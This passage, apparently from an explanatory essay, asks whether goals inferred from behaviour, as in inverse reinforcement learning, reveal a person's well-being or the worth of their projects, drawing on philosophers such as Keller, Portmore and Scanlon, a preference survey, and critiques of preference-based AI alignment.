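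| Similar episodes repeat | Her thousands of entries, and records of other lexicographers | How she would have acted if her life had gone differently |
| Value depends only on the present state | Her responses to several ways of finishing the book | Which of several reward machines with the same predictions is correct |
| The payoff comes within her lifetime | Her instructions to her assistants | Whether a version that she never considered would meet her goal |

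## Whether an inferred goal shows well-being or the value of a project

An observer may correctly infer that Ilse wanted her dictionary to exist without knowing whether its completion, 16 years after her death, did her any good. A person's *well-being* is how well her life goes for her, and people pursue many things for reasons other than their own well-being. Philosophers disagree about how success in a project affects well-being, so they can draw different conclusions about a person's well-being from the same correctly inferred goal.

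### Success as a benefit in itself

In *Welfare and the Achievement of Goals*, Keller (2004) considers whether achieving a goal benefits a person apart from anything else it brings. According to what he calls the Instrumental View, achieving a goal is good for you only if what you achieve would have been good for you even if it hadn't been your goal. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is good for people, would say that a happy life benefits you and eating a bowl of gravel doesn't, whichever is your goal.

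Keller thinks that achieving any goal, however foolish, improves a person's life in one respect. He accepts that someone who wants to eat gravel is better off failing, because the harm would be much larger than that benefit.

Portmore (2007) explains in *Welfare, Achievement, and Self-Sacrifice* that a person has a goal only if she intends to bring something about through her own efforts, and achieves it only if those efforts help to produce it. Someone who starts a company to get rich, goes bankrupt and then inherits millions from an uncle has what she wanted but has not achieved her goal. The goals that inverse planning infers meet the first condition, since the agent is trying to bring them about. To judge whether the second is met, an observer must know how the result came about. Ilse's own entries and her training of the assistants helped to produce the dictionary, so its completion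 could count as partly her achievement.

Scanlon (1996), in *The Status of Well-Being*, gives a more restricted view, which he says owes much to chapter 12 of Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom*. On this view, success improves a person's life if the aim is rational, meaning that nothing about the aim gives her good reason to revise or abandon it. People therefore can't improve their lives by adopting a long list of easy aims, because the chance to achieve an aim is not normally a good reason to have it. Keller's view implies that easy aims do help, and Portmore notes that Keller acknowledges this.

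Scanlon also thinks an aim has to be part of the person's life. If someone merely wants a distant star to contain certain elements, her life goes no better when it does. Her life may go better if she is an astronomer who has spent her career on a theory that the star confirms. Scanlon contrasts this view with a narrower notion of well-being described by the philosopher Shelly Kagan, on which a benefit must change the person's body or mind. On that notion, nothing that happened after Ilse's death could have benefited her.

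Dorsey (2011), in *First steps in an axiology of goals*, asks how much projects are worth. What he calls a *global project* arises from a person's actions and decisions and ties them together over a large part of her life. Some global projects have an end point, such as climbing K2. Others, such as being a philosopher, succeed for as long as the person keeps them up. If Ilse's project was to be a lexicographer, she succeeded at it for forty years, even though an observer looking for a finished dictionary would record a failure. A person can also have a global project without knowing it, as someone in Dorsey's example does when he drifts into a successful career in accountancy.

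Dorsey asks how projects compare with small pleasures such as a good meal, and how much projects matter for people whose lives are going badly compared with people who are better off. He offers his answers as exploratory. Any program that adds up a person's rewards puts the project and the meal on the same scale, so it implies an answer to the first question.

### Well-being as how life feels

Experience-based views deny that success matters in itself. *The Elements of Well-Being* explains that, for hedonists, a failed life project does not in itself reduce a person's welfare. Her welfare depends on how her life feels from the inside, which may be affected by her belief that she has succeeded even if she has not. If Ilse died happy in the false belief that her assistants had already finished, a hedonist would say that the belief did her as much good as a true one.

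Scanlon's main objection to hedonism compares two equally happy people. One is happy because she has devoted friends. The people the other takes for friends are deceiving her, and she never finds out. Scanlon thinks the first life is better for the person who lives it. A hedonist has to say that the two lives are equally good, though she can add that people usually discover deception and are hurt by it.

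On an experience-based view, well-being depends on experienced utility. An inferred reward function measures decision utility, so an observer who accepts this view can't determine well-being from it.

### Caring about more than one's own good

A project can also matter to someone without benefiting her. Scanlon separates well-being from the *worthiness* of a life, which includes its contribution to other goods, and from its *choiceworthiness*, which is whether a person has most reason to choose it, all things considered. He describes someone who gives up a valued ambition to help his family. The new life may contain more joy and less stress, and he may have been right to choose it, but it can still be worse for him because of what he would have accomplished by pursuing the ambition.

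Scanlon argues that people seldom need the idea of well-being when they make their own decisions. A researcher looking for a cure thinks about the disease and the patients. If someone asked why she was doing it, "because it improves my life" would be an odd answer, even if it were true. A friend, a benefactor, or an observer who wants to help has more use for the idea.

The philosopher Bernard Williams used the term *ground projects* for the commitments that give a person's life its meaning and give her a reason to keep living. Calling such a project a benefit may miss its importance, because without it she might not care much about other benefits. *Sacrifices, Aspirations and Morality* (Rivera, 2007) draws on Williams's later work to argue that moral theories may allow for people's ethical projects but still fail to explain them. For example, people sometimes demand more of themselves than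 any of these theories require.

### The objection from self-sacrifice

If well-being were getting what one most wants, self-sacrifice would seem impossible. A man who gives up his ambition to help his family does what he most wants to do, given the circumstances, so he would always be better off for it. The same problem arises for an observer who fits a reward function to his choice and treats that function as a measure of his well-being. The function has to rank helping his family above the ambition, so the observer would conclude that he gained from the sacrifice.

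Heathwood replies in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* that even the simplest desire theory allows for self-sacrifice if it takes the right form, such as one that adds up how far a life satisfies all the desires in it. Suppose the man's wish to help his family has a strength of 10, and acting on it frustrates weaker desires with a combined strength of 15 over the following years. He has done what he most wanted and is worse off by 5. To judge whether the choice made him better off, an observer would then need to know about the later desires as well as the choice.

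The objection also affects views closer to Keller's. In *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, Raibley (2013) holds that it is good for people to realize goals, activities and relationships with which they strongly and stably identify. People often identify most strongly with the causes for which they give up the most, and Raibley lists self-sacrifice among the problems for this approach.

Portmore accepts that achievement can benefit people, but disagrees with Keller's view that an achievement contributes more when more productive effort went into it. Portmore points out that this view would give people a reason to waste effort. If two authors' complete works were equally rewarding, but one author's came in more volumes, Keller's view would imply that a reader does better to choose that author, because the extra trips to the library take more effort.

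Portmore proposes that the more of her own well-being a person has given up for a goal, the more she gains by achieving it. In his example, two athletes, Fred and Greg, train equally hard for an Olympic medal. Fred loves training and is happy to be away from home. Greg dislikes it and misses his wife and children. Portmore thinks Greg has more to gain from winning, because if he loses, he will have given up those years for nothing.

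Anyone who holds an achievement view can avoid recommending suffering as a way to gain more from success. Portmore suggests they say that success can *redeem* a sacrifice but never more than make up for it. Suppose training lowers Greg's well-being by 20 points and Fred's by none. Winning can then give Greg back up to 20 points, in addition to whatever the medal is worth to both men. The sacrifice alone never leaves him better off than if he had not needed to make it.

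The limit removes the incentive to suffer, but it makes complete redemption hard to describe. If Greg gets back all 20 points, it is unclear how he is still worse off for having trained. An achievement theorist who wants to say that some successful projects seriously harm the people who pursue them should hold that redemption is usually incomplete.

### Whether a failed project was a loss

Portmore describes a scientist, Dr Smith, who spends most of her adult life looking for a cure for Alzheimer's disease. She neglects her family and works partly in secret, so she gets no professional recognition. She finds the cure but collapses on her way to publish it. A stranger who objects to her methods destroys the only records, and she dies a few days later. She wanted to cure people, and would not have made these sacrifices just to discover a cure that nobody could use.

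According to hedonism, her work was good or bad for her depending on how it felt, so the destruction of the records did not harm her if she never learned of it. Keller's view implies that she missed the benefit of achieving her goal, although the work may have benefited her in other ways. Portmore considers the outcome a terrible misfortune for her, because her sacrifices remain unredeemed. Some philosophers think that developing and using one's abilities is good in itself, in which case her effort did her some good despite the failure.

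On Scanlon's account, the researcher's life went less well because a worthwhile aim of hers failed. She may still have had good reason to choose the research, since its possible benefit to patients counted in its favour whether or not it would benefit her. An observer who concluded from the outcome that she should have done something else would be confusing how well her life went with whether the research was worth choosing.

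A plan that appears to fail sometimes achieves what the agent wanted. Portmore imagines prisoners of war who risk their lives to build a bridge, which their own side then destroys. If they built it to feel like human beings again, the destruction does not make their work pointless. An observer who assumed their goal was a standing bridge would mistake what they wanted and misjudge what they lost.

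A failed plan can also turn out to be worthwhile for a reason the agent never had in mind. Portmore's example is Dave, who takes a second job to pay for his daughter's education. She dies just before starting college, and he spends the savings on a more comfortable retirement for himself and his wife. Portmore says Dave's sacrifice was not in vain if he would have been willing to do the extra work for that retirement. To assess what Dave lost, an observer who has correctly inferred his original goal must also know what else he would have worked for.

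A project's value can also depend on what happens after it ends. Portmore compares two men who each have ten miserable years in a first marriage and then ten happy years in a second. One learns from the first marriage how to make the second work, and the other learns nothing. Portmore thinks the life of the man who learned went better, even though both lives contained the same amounts of happiness and success. If an observer's record stopped at the divorce, the two lives would look equally bad.

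Abandoned aims raise a similar difficulty. Scanlon describes someone who spends years building a political movement and then leaves it. If the aim was worthwhile and he was mistaken to give it up, Scanlon is inclined to say that the movement's later success makes his life better. If he has since joined an opposing group, the success of either might make his life better, depending on whether its aim was worthwhile, how much time and effort he gave it and how much he contributed. An observer therefore can't assume that only a person's latest goal matters to his well-being.

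### What a value learner would infer

A *value learner* is a program that tries to infer what matters to people, often by IRL. Suppose one watches Fred and Greg train for years and correctly infers that both want a medal, but neither wins. Their recorded actions are the same, so the program assigns them the same goal. To assess their well-being, it would need further evidence, and each view of well-being would require different evidence.

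| If well-being depends on | Who did worse? | What the program needs besides the goal |
|---|---|---|
| How life feels | Greg, who disliked the training and missed his family | Reports of how both men felt |
| Achievement, in proportion to productive effort | Neither, since both missed the same benefit | The result, and how much of their effort would have helped to produce it |
| Redeeming sacrifices | Greg, who gave up more for nothing | What each man would otherwise have done, and what he would have accepted in return |
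| Success in worthwhile aims | Neither, if the aim was equally important in both lives | Whether the medal was worth pursuing, and how much of each life it shaped |

The program could instead report only that both men cared about winning. That would be correct if the aim were to find out what they valued, and it would make no claim about their well-being.

The choice of view can change which actions look like mistakes. Economists and psychologists usually treat it as a fallacy to continue with something because of what one has already spent on it. Portmore thinks it can be reasonable, because continuing may redeem the earlier sacrifice. Suppose a man has paid for a concert ticket that he can't return. He would get 3 points of enjoyment from the concert and 5 from staying at home, but he goes because using the ticket is worth another 3 points to him. A program that models only future enjoyment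 will infer either that he would enjoy the concert more or that he made an error. To represent Portmore's explanation in an MDP, the modeler would have to include the ticket's price in the state.

A program also has to determine which movements reveal what a person values. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks an airline pilot, who hits back by reflex. If the program uses standard software to label the actions, it has already assumed an answer to whether the blow reflects the pilot's values. By Portmore's definition, the reflex expresses no goal, because the pilot did not intend to bring anything about.

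### When preferences are evidence of welfare

Economists have often treated preference satisfaction as a measure of welfare. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics* (2009), the philosopher Daniel Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson argue that the two are different. People's preferences often concern other people or moral principles. Even when people are thinking only of themselves, false beliefs can lead them to prefer what is worse for them. Hausman and McPherson conclude that preferences are at best evidence of welfare, and that this evidence is reliable when people are concerned with their own interests and are reasonably good judges of what will serve them.

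The strength of this evidence depends on how often the conditions hold. Suppose that when they do, the option a person chooses is better for her 90% of the time, and when they don't, it is better for her half the time. An observer who thinks there is a 60% chance that the conditions hold should be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74% confident that her choice benefits her. If the chance is only 20%, the figure falls to 58%. (These numbers are invented.)

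Long projects are likely to meet neither condition. Dr Smith was thinking of her patients, and few people can judge at 30 how forty years of work will turn out for them. Her choices are strong evidence that she cared about a cure, but only weak evidence that looking for one was good for her. Someone who picks one brand of painkiller over another after years of headaches comes much closer to meeting both conditions.

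Hausman and McPherson point out that economists can use preferences in this way without first settling on a theory of well-being. This works for the painkiller because hedonists and achievement theorists can agree that relief from a headache is good for you. It works less well for a failed project, where the theories disagree about whether there was any loss.

### A survey of what people would trade

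In *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025) measured how much people care about happiness compared with other things. They collected over a million hypothetical choices about 126 aspects of life from 3,358 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Participants first rated their level of an aspect over the past year on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chose between changes of one to eight points in two aspects, with everything else staying the same. One question offered an increase either in the happiness of their family or in how much others honoured the participant's cultures and traditions.

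From these choices, the researchers estimated the value that people place on one extra point of each aspect.

| Aspect | Value of one extra point, compared with the average aspect |
|---|---|
| Your children's health | 67 times |
| Aspects related to family well-being, financial stability and health | Typically 5 to 20 times |
| How satisfied you are with your life | About twice |

Participants therefore valued one extra point for their children's health about 33 times as much as one extra point of their own life satisfaction. Benjamin and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which people were willing to sacrifice happiness and life satisfaction for other things.

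These results count against using happiness or life satisfaction as a complete measure of what people want. They do not refute hedonism, which is a theory of what is good for people and allows them to want other things. A parent who would give up some happiness for a child's health may be making a sacrifice, or may have a better life because the child is well. The survey can't distinguish these possibilities. The researchers acknowledge that philosophers separate preference, value and well-being. They expected the differences to be small in their survey, but the differences could be large for a parent's choice about a child.

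The survey gives only limited support to the idea that people care about distant causes. Aspects about helping others and global public goods ranked in the bottom tenth, along with status. Someone like Dr Smith may be unusual, and the researchers found large differences between individuals. The estimates also depend on what people already have, since an extra point of health is worth more to someone whose health is poor.

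The exact figures warrant caution because participants made no real sacrifices and were not representative of the US population, and because the study is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. Participants may also have wanted to give respectable answers. Aspects with more socially desirable answers did tend to score higher, but social desirability explained only 15% of the variation.

### Preferences as a target for AI

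AI *alignment* is the attempt to make AI systems behave safely and in line with human values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, argues that most work on alignment gives preferences too large a role. It criticizes the assumptions that preferences represent human values adequately, that rational people maximize the satisfaction of their preferences, and that AI systems should therefore aim to satisfy the preferences of one or more people.

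A preference shows which option someone ranks higher, but not why. It also puts all values on a single scale, although some may be *incommensurable*, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equal. In Portmore's example, a teacher named Ed gets a last-minute chance to fly on the space shuttle, but he will miss the birth of his first child if he accepts. Suppose he cannot rank the two. If they were exactly equal, a slightly longer flight would make the shuttle the better option. If it would not, the two are not equal, and no pair of numbers can represent his attitude.

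Ed can be rational without a complete ranking, which supports the paper's claim that rational agents need not maximize expected utility. Defenders of a single scale sometimes object that a person with gaps in his ranking can be exploited. Ed could swap the longer flight for the birth, then the birth for the shorter flight, and end up with something worse than he started with. But he can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one he has already given up. The paper adds that expected utility theory does not distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones.

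Its alternative is to align each system with standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant. These standards should promote mutual benefit and limit harm among people whose values differ. An assistant helping Greg might then have to be honest about his chances and respect his decision to continue. It could do both without knowing whether a medal would improve his life.

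A defender of preferences could reply that nobody has to treat them as a complete account of values. Scanlon notes that formal theories of choice are most plausible when they take preferences as a person's conclusions about what is desirable, which leaves room for reasons behind those conclusions. This is a good answer if a program only has to carry out a choice someone has made, but a weaker one if the program has to act in new circumstances, where the person's reasons would lead to a different choice.

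Another reply is that replacing preferences with standards risks paternalism. Scanlon describes a common view that individual preferences should be sovereign in political decisions because second-guessing them would be paternalistic. A standard for assistants could partly address this concern by requiring them to respect the user's decisions. But it would still have to specify when an assistant may refuse, and people will disagree about that.

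Someone also has to set the standards, and a fair way of setting them would presumably take account of what people want. People's preferences would then help determine the rules for assistants, even if individual assistants no longer aimed to satisfy them. The relevant preferences would be about how assistants should treat people, and no record of Greg's training would reveal those.
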